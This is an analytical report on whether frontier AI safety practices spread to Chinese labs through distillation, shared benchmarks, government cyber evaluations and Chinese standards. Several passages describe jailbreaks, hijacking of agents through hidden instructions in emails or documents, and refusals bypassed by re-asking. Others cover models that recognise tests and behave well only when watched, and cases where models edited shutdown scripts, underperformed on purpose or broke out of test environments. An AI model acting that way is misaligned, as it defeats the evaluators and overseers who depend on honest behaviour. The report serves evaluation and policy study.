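This hidden channel probably matters little between Claude and its Chinese rivals. König and colleagues studied teachers and students from one family, and note that the effect may fail between fundamentally different models. Nief and colleagues found it unreliable even within a family. It appeared only when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's question. In one test,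 the student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. König and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, so their ratios may not hold for a lab that trains all of a model's weights. If caution can spread through this channel, developers who distil one Qwen model into another are the most likely to benefit.

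### Teaching refusal on purpose

Distillation can teach refusal if the lab wants it to. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a copy of the student, which made the copy refuse every request, even harmless ones. They compared the copy with the original to find the 50 tokens whose probability the refusal direction raised most consistently. The student then wrote its own answers to 100 harmful requests, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only, to try to preserve most of the student's skill.

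On Qwen2.5-7B, average compliance across seven sets of harmful requests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average score for general ability rose from 68.9 to 69.2. Compliance fell less on two Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. All these models had already had safety training, so Li and colleagues were strengthening existing refusals. Still, 100 harmful requests were enough because the training contained nothing else, whereas the 100 refusals in the earlier example would have little effect among a million answers.

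Copying refusals from another lab's model appears to be harder. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to train student models on safe refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which left the students less safe than before. One proposed explanation is that distillation magnified the teacher's weaknesses, since jailbreaks worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time. Another is that the teacher's refusals come from complex internal reasoning, while the student learns only from the result. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that safety data from larger teachers did not reliably give students a better balance of safety and reasoning. Students also lost some reasoning ability when they learned from a similarly sized teacher in a different model family.

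Anthropic is therefore right about the default outcome when a lab copies only skills, but "do not transfer" is too strong as a general rule. A lab that wants its model to refuse harmful requests can train it to do so with little effort, and may get better results without using Claude as the teacher. If a distilled model does not refuse them, that reflects what its developer chose to train for.

### Do students inherit gaps in cyber skill?

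A teacher model's refusals might also leave the student less skilled in the areas they cover. If Claude won't write attack code, a student of Claude is trained on few examples of it and could end up worse at hacking than at everything else. This seems to fit the lag of open-weight models, which is six to seven months for cyber skills and only three or four overall.

But hacking relies heavily on programming and long multi-step work, which the teacher supplies freely. Anthropic wrote in its September report that, in its own research, a distilled model could help achieve dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either. Anthropic gave no figures, and the finding supports its case against distillation, but the claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task. A lab can also train missing hacking skills itself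 through reinforcement learning, since many hacking exercises have checkable answers. Anthropic lists cyber capabilities among the things targeted by Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, which is the model behind the estimate of six to seven months.

The longer lag has other possible causes. Chinese labs may have put more effort into ordinary programming, which customers pay for. They may also lack access to the best teacher models, since Anthropic's Mythos models are closed to the general public and Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil them. A direct test would distil two students from one teacher, one with the teacher's cyber safeguards on and one with them off, and compare the students on the same attacks. Without such a test, there is only weak evidence that students inherit the gap. Even if they do, the gap offers little lasting protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can download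 the weights and train them on hacking exercises.

### Behaviour and procedures

Training on Claude's answers can at most reproduce Claude's behavior. Like a technical report, the answers leave out the monitoring, the security and the authority to stop a release. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns by comparing traffic across thousands of accounts, and a model could be trained on all 16 million exchanges without learning how to do this. A lab whose model refuses exactly as Claude does may still have no safety policy and have run no dangerous-capability evaluation.

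Distillation can widen the gap between a lab's capabilities and its safety procedures. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that it significantly shortens development. But it doesn't shorten the time needed to hire security staff or build a test for biological-weapons risks, so a lab's model may be ready well before its procedures are.

Anthropic says that Moonshot silently sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from some people who used its models through coding tools. If so, Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring applied to those requests without either lab having to adopt any safeguards. A researcher who tested Kimi's safety through Moonshot's own service at that time might have been testing Claude, which is a good reason to run such tests on downloaded weights.

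## Shared benchmarks and outside tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anyone who has one can test a model from any lab, whether or not the lab cooperates. AI developers have long used benchmarks to compare models' skills, and researchers now build them to measure dangers too. A public table of biological or cyber risks may include a model whose developers have never read a frontier safety policy.

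### How a test carries a norm

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the company Scale AI led the team that released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in 2024. The benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The team chose questions whose answers would help an attacker prepare but are not dangerous in themselves. A lab that runs WMDP adopts the team's view of which harms matter. It gets a percentage score to report and can expect outsiders to check it, because anyone can download the questions.

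WMDP has no pass mark, so a new lab can adopt the practice of measuring a danger without committing to act on the result.

WMDP is a capability test, because it measures what a model knows. Safeguard tests measure whether a model will help, usually by sending it harmful requests and counting the refusals. The difference matters when comparing labs. Suppose model A completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, and model B completes 30. The public can use A only through a service that blocks 95% of such requests, while B never refuses. If the blocking is random, an attacker who can't get around A's safeguards gets about three completed tasks from A and 30 from B. A looks twice as dangerous on capability alone, but B is ten times as useful to that attacker. An attacker who could get around the safeguards would still prefer A.

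### Foreign tests on a Chinese platform

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The first results covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four risk areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

Concordia takes many of its tests from abroad. It uses the cyber and chemistry parts of WMDP, hacking exercises from Stanford's CyBench, and LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions from the American non-profit FutureHouse. LAB-Bench includes planning cloning experiments and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Anthropic has used parts of it in its own pre-release testing, so a test set used in an originating lab's safety work is now also used in a Chinese evaluation, though by an independent evaluator rather than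 a replicating lab. Concordia also uses SciKnowEval, from Zhejiang University.

Concordia combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index. It also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety, model B scores 60 and 40, and model C scores 70 and 75. A and B belong to this group, but C does not, because A is more capable and less safe. Most of the models in the group were reasoning models, which were far more capable than the others but about as safe.

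In the first results, the highest risk index recorded so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The Claude and GPT families' indices stayed low. Those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early, then fell back for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, so the problem among newer labs is not limited to Chinese ones. The platform can't have caused the Chinese labs' improvement, because those models came out before it opened.

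How safe a model looks depends heavily on the test. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refused more than four in five harmful biology questions. On another benchmark, SOSBench-Bio, only 15% of them refused that many, and 35% refused fewer than one in five.

On 29 May, Concordia reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that refusals are easy to train and count, and that regulators and journalists notice when they fail. Loss of control is harder to measure. In 2025, Concordia relied partly on MASK, a test of honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. The SafeSteer experiments showed that a lab can strengthen refusals with a hundred well-chosen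 examples, but nobody has an equally simple method for making models honest.

In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is consistent with the spring finding, since risk can grow while safeguards improve if capability grows faster. But Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so part of the increase may come from a change of method.

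Chinese researchers also build their own tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory describes its programme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). With two other Chinese institutions, it also created PACEbench, a cyberattack benchmark with several machines, uncertain targets and active defences. According to AI Safety in China, seven frontier models managed some simple tasks in late 2025, but none got past a defence such as a web application firewall, which filters traffic to a website. AISI's simulated networks still had no active defences in July 2026, so the Chinese testers were ahead in this respect.

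### CAICT's anonymous results

The Chinese state's most regular tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it released results for 15 open models that write code. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

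The models did poorly in the full results, which CAICT published that November. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced prompt attacks. When CAICT asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

The figure for attack code depends on both how capable a model is and how often it refuses. A model that produced no working attack may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. A more capable model with the same safeguards would look worse on this test, and a lab could not tell from the figure alone whether to improve its refusal training.

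CAICT also keeps most of its results anonymous. A company choosing a coding model can't find out which two were high-risk, and a reader can't tell whether one lab did consistently worse. Anonymity presumably encourages companies to take part, since they register for the tests voluntarily. They can show customers the certificates CAICT issues, while bad results stay anonymous. The labs probably learn their own scores and can fix the problems the tests reveal, but they face little of the public pressure that makes benchmarks effective elsewhere.

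In the November report, CAICT compared Chinese tests with foreign ones and found that the methods overlap but the subjects differ. Foreign testers put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers put more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. For example, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content-security risk. Researchers at American labs also read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, though with a different aim. In the November report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term, and it did not discuss biological or nuclear misuse.

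CAICT's stated priorities then changed quickly. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, along with tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. According to AI Safety in China, this was the most comprehensive overhaul since the benchmark began in 2024, and it followed a year in which published results covered only hallucinations and coding models.

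The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. Its first results of the year were for agents on phones and other devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT's inclusion of frontier risks in a national benchmark is a sign that the norm has spread, but it had not yet published scores for most of those risks.

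### US tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. The model scored 93.1% on mathematics competition problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on the hacking exercises in CyBench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better on those exercises than DeepSeek V3.1.

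CAISI published a test of censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, but no test of whether the model would refuse to help an attacker. The censorship test measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI thus treated as a defect behavior close to what China's content-security rules require. No Chinese lab can fully satisfy both the US and Chinese governments on this point, so "safety test" is a poor description unless the tester also names the harm.

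CAISI's next major report on a Chinese model was much closer to a frontier safety evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports capability, safeguards and security against hijacking in separate chapters. To combine capability scores from many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. The probability that model i solves task j is

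p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 20% chance at a task, its odds are one to four. A model 400 points higher has odds of ten to four, or a 71% chance.

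CAISI then looked for an American model of similar ability. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 on overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on cyber ability. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four in cyber. Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models instead show a longer lag in cyber than overall. Which lag is longer evidently depends on the tasks the testers choose.

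CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), each with up to 300 turns. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks unless the request sounds malicious, which an attacker can avoid by not stating the purpose.

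GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models in the test, though less often than other Chinese models. It did better against hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded against it. An automated system that kept searching for new attacks needed more tries against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking protects the customer as well as the public, so Z.ai had a commercial reason to improve its model's resistance.

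Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards, and CAISI's tests were the only ones on record. Outside verification normally confirms something the developer has reported. CAISI's tests had no reported results to confirm, so they do not raise Z.ai's own level of adoption.

The protections in place varied between tests, which matters when comparing these scores. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for the capability tests, to measure their full skill. It switched them back on for the safeguard and hijacking tests, because the public uses the models with filters. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in every test, as it would for anyone who downloads it. The models' built-in refusals stayed on throughout.

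The capability scores therefore compare skill fairly, but they do not show what an ordinary user could get from an American model. The safeguard scores compare a filtered service with Z.ai's bare weights. This comparison is right for judging which model an attacker would choose, but it is weak evidence of how Z.ai's training compares with Anthropic's. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which might be safer than the downloaded model. CAISI adds that its safeguard results are a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

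CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips for Chinese AI companies, so it has a national interest in the results. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking compares the model's downloads with those of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has more to do with competition than danger. But CAISI does not appear to have tried to make GLM-5.2 look bad. It reported the model's strengths, reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check its set-up, and used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%. CAICT has a similar conflict of interest, since it tests Chinese companies for a ministry that also promotes their industry.

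CAISI's benchmarks also illustrate why good tests are hard to share. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has never released, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The gap may be wider on PortBench because public questions get into training data, or because GPQA has become too easy to separate strong models. Either way, testers have good reason to keep their best tests private. CAISI's tests for hijacking, cyber misuse and biological misuse are all private, so Z.ai can't adopt them.

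### The cyber lag and the joint test of Kimi K3

The UK institute's July 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber skill comes from two kinds of test. AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight need more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had already found the two models about equal on different tasks, which makes both results more believable.

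The upper end of the range comes from GLM-5.2's result on the simulated corporate network. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. So DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was greater than the headline range suggests. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

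Safeguards hardly affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

Price may matter to attackers as much as the lag does. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Repeated attempts would help with tasks the model completes only occasionally, but not much if it got stuck at the same step every time.

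That same month, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used the British network and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit at each stage, from crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

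| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% without once achieving arbitrary code execution because the test gave partial credit. It trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and on this evidence Moonshot had not replicated the most dangerous cyber skill. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest closed models. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

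Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking the network. The American models ran without their outer filters, as in CAISI's earlier report, so the last column shows abilities that the public versions would partly block. Kimi K3 resembles model B in the earlier example.

Shen (2026) reports the American figure for ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and notes that the testers did not name the models behind it. The figure is well above the 57.2% that CAISI had reported for Anthropic's Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, so the group probably included a stronger model. Outsiders can't check an average of unnamed models, and the same complaint applies to CAICT. Small differences in these scores also mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report and 24% in the joint test.

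The institutes published their first results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This shows that outside testers can report on an open-weight model while its developer can still hold it back. However, the institutes had time for only a selection of cyber tests, and Moonshot had no duty to wait for them.

Later Chinese models were stronger. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the cyber lag has "broadly held".

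### Models that recognise a test

All these results rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, describes how a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to appear less dangerous. It could hide a skill in a capability test. In a test of its tendencies, such as whether it deceives users or resists shutdown, it could behave well only because it expects someone to be watching.

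In 2026, Neo Research, an independent testing lab, tested whether Chinese models recognise a test scenario and adjust to it. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at nearly 80%. V4-Pro's low score is not especially reassuring, because its written reasoning showed that it recognised the fictional scenario, and the researchers thought it was too weak a reasoner to act on that consistently.

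If they are right, models learn to recognize tests as they become more capable, so a developer that replicates frontier AI gets a model that can do this even if it adopts nothing from other labs. This would also make the developer's own tests less trustworthy. Clement Neo, who founded the lab, says in the announcement of his talk *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests* that a developer's testing might not reflect how the model behaves after release.

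Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour much. In one experiment, researchers added or removed remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of eight open-weight models, six of them Chinese. The models' answers shifted only slightly across four benchmarks. This is good evidence about suspicions that a model writes down, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

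The effect on the government cyber tests is hard to predict. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build exploits, so neither showed false caution on those tasks. They may even have complied because they treated the tasks as harmless exercises, in which case they might refuse more often in a real attack. If a model hid its skills, the lag would look longer than it is. False good behaviour is more likely on the malicious requests and biological questions, because they look like safety tests and a refusal counts as success.

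Testers can at least measure the problem. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) mixed transcripts from current safety evaluations with transcripts of ordinary use to find out how well models tell them apart and which benchmarks they spot most easily. Their method works with any test written for Inspect, the free evaluation software that AISI publishes and CAISI also uses. If Concordia or CAICT wrote their tests for Inspect, they could check them in the same way and replace the ones that models recognise most often.

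## National standards and the reach of foreign law

A lab can release a model that does badly on the tests run by Concordia or by the American and British institutes, but a company launching a chatbot in China must first pass a security assessment. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the tests for that assessment. It has also published some of the Chinese state's most detailed warnings about catastrophic AI risk, but has not yet turned them into tests of the same kind.

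### From a framework to a duty

TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator for the internet, data and AI. In principle, a safety idea passes through four stages. It first appears in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that describes risks and suggests responses. TC260 then adds it to a list of standards it plans to write. The first such list, the AI Safety Standards System, came out in January 2025. In the third stage, TC260 writes the standard, usually as a GB/T standard, where the T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended". Finally, the idea becomes a requirement when a regulator uses the standard to decide whether a company may launch.

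CAC makes that decision under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which it issued in 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. To pass, a provider must show that its model meets the aims of Article 4, which include upholding "core socialist values", avoiding discrimination and respecting individual rights. GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard from April 2025, turns those aims into specific tests. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, notes that nobody can legally launch a model in China without filing it with CAC and passing CAC's standards. The recommended standard is therefore effectively mandatory for a lab that wants to launch a chatbot there.

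The Interim Measures came first, in August 2023. TC260 published a technical document with tests for them in February 2024, and the first framework followed in September 2024. The tests therefore implement the 2023 rules and draw little on the framework. The framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control have yet to pass through the later stages.

The Interim Measures also fit open-weight models badly. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop a model without offering such a service. Uploading weights for foreign programmers to download doesn't count as offering one. The leading labs go through the assessment only because they also run chatbots in China.

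Emergency planning has moved in a similar direction but has added little for developers to do. In February 2025 the government's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260 issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. AI Safety in China noted that the guidelines don't explicitly address frontier risks, and that the revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

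### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI safety governance framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first two versions and finds that TC260 already warned in version 1.0 that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. Version 2.0 kept the warning and divided the risks more finely. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a separate heading for cyberattacks, where TC260 warns that someone with little skill can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language, and that an agent may begin an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task.

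The treatment of loss of control changed more. Version 1.0 presented it as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness. Version 2.0 made preventing it a governance principle and added technical measures such as kill switches. Version 3.0 describes specific behaviours, warning that models may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do, or refuse a user's instructions. The preface says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help make better ones, and that humans may lose control of its pace and direction. TC260 also calls for research towards shared norms on catastrophic risks.

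The framework has become more specific about open weights without opposing them. Geopolitechs lists open-source security among the measures in version 2.0, and Zhang and colleagues note that the framework acknowledges the potential for misuse. Version 3.0 makes the same point as AISI, that safeguards can be removed, and adds that the developer cannot repair every copy. But the same paragraph also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them, so it does not read as advice to keep weights private.

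TC260 rarely cites foreign documents, so it is hard to tell how much of the series came from abroad. It presents the series as implementing China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. The two extreme risks in version 1.0 had appeared the year before in the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed along with the United States and Britain, so foreign influence is plausible but unproven. The measures added in version 2.0, such as watermarks and adversarial training, were common in the international literature and have no single source.

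Version 3.0 shows clearer traces of foreign research. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 describes models that edited or disabled a shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It credits only "industry reports", but the shutdown case closely matches experiments on OpenAI's o3 that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025, and the break-ins resemble incidents at American labs in the summer of 2026. Chinese officials do read such work. A 2025 report on AI governance by writers from CAICT, two ministries and an industry alliance, translated by ChinAI, cites a German paper on jailbreaks, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index.

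TC260 seems to have adopted foreign evidence about risks but not the foreign procedure for dealing with them. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied duties to a model's capabilities. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The second factor is a measure of capability, but the other two depend on use, which a lab can't know on the day it publishes weights.

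The framework also has no legal force. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated version 2.0 as a useful sign of how Chinese policymakers think and a possible preview of future standards. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprinted a state television interview about version 3.0, in which the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called the framework a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to even though it isn't mandatory. The interviewer added that it sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models. Like the old DeepSeek licence, these red lines restrict users more than developers and are hard to enforce once the weights have left the country.

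In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research says checking could combine self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. If regulators applied this system to dangerous capabilities, it would reach level 6 on the scale of adoption. But an official from CAC's own technical centre says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

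### What GB/T 45654-2025 tests

The existing assessment is strict about other risks. GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, covers 31 risks in five groups: eight risks to core socialist values, nine of discrimination, five of commercial wrongdoing, seven to the rights of other people and two to the reliability of specialised services. The first group includes undermining national unity and endangering national security, as well as some risks that any country would recognise, such as promoting terrorism. None of the 31 is about helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control.

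According to China Media Project, the standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every language and type of content the service offers. The pass marks below come from TC260-003, the February 2024 technical document on which the national standard is based.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
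|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, filtered by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the main question bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

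Suppose a lab has clean training data and tests its new chatbot on the minimum number of questions. The assessors accept 930 of the 1,000 answers, and 900 would have been enough. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, three more than required. But it fails for being too cautious, because it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the limit is 15. If the lab retrains it and the two refusal counts become 286 and 14, it passes.

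The last test stops a lab from passing with a model that avoids every difficult subject. The questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer has to teach it acceptable political answers as well as when to refuse. The lab's engineers learn a good deal from this about measuring refusals and the drawbacks of refusing too much. They could apply the same skills to dangerous capabilities if anyone asked them to.

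In the example, the chatbot could give full instructions for making a nerve agent every time it was asked and still pass, because none of the 31 risks requires the lab to test for this. Adding weapons to the list wouldn't necessarily help. If the 1,000 questions are split evenly across 31 risks, each risk gets about 32. A model could then fail every question on three risks, about 97 in all, and still score at least 90%. An average is suitable for mildly offensive answers, where a few failures do limited harm, but not for a risk where a single useful answer could lead to disaster. This is why frontier safety policies set separate thresholds for each danger.

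TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It has no question bank or pass mark for these risks, so a lab could comply just by paying attention, and an assessor has no way to measure that.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the standard's numerical thresholds show that regulators are willing to set quantitative requirements, and that regulators could extend the existing assessments to severe risks. Regulators do have the administrative machinery, and it reaches every lab with a public chatbot in China, which no foreign safety policy can do. But tests for severe risks need different staff. Someone with a list of political rules can mark an answer about Taiwan, whereas judging whether a model helps with virology takes a virologist and, for the best tests,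 a comparison with people who don't have the model.

### The working group of 2026

The body most likely to write such tests is WG9, an AI safety working group that TC260 set up on 20 March 2026. It took over from a group that had also dealt with quantum computing and other technologies. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote its own frontier risk framework with Concordia in 2025. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for security evaluation. AI Safety in China reported that, at the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results.

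Concordia has since joined WG9 too. The group is led by people who wrote a Chinese frontier safety framework, so it is a good example of DiMaggio and Powell's professional channel, in which experts carry their ideas with them. These experts still have to agree with the police and the emergency team on what to write first.

TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, were more ordinary than the topics of Zhou's speech. They cover grading AI applications by risk, assessing the maturity of a company's security, services that imitate human companions, agents, safeguards, and data protection. Weapons and loss of control are not listed by name, although work on agents and safeguards could touch on both.

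Agents had become an urgent concern because of OpenClaw, an agent program that spread quickly in China early in the year. The industry ministry, the emergency team and the Ministry of State Security all warned about it. TC260 then released a 90-page report on agents that listed 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) says that the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and misused tools, but also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. OpenClaw, which millions of people were installing, seems to have influenced the standards agenda faster than any foreign policy document did.

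The group has worked quickly. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at its second plenary meeting in May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, described plans for standards covering AI from development to deployment, without a timetable. As of spring, the list of planned standards was still the one from January 2025, which followed version 1.0 of the framework. A new list would show whether TC260 intends to write standards for the catastrophic risks in version 3.0.

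A national AI law in China could require safety practices more directly. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a future law to make developers monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" from foundation models, and two other groups of legal scholars have made their own proposals. But writers in state media argued that April that the time wasn't right for a unified law, and the government has not committed to one.

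### Export controls and open weights

China's commerce ministry may have more influence over open-weight releases than the country's safety regulators. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the ministry led closed-door talks starting in June 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

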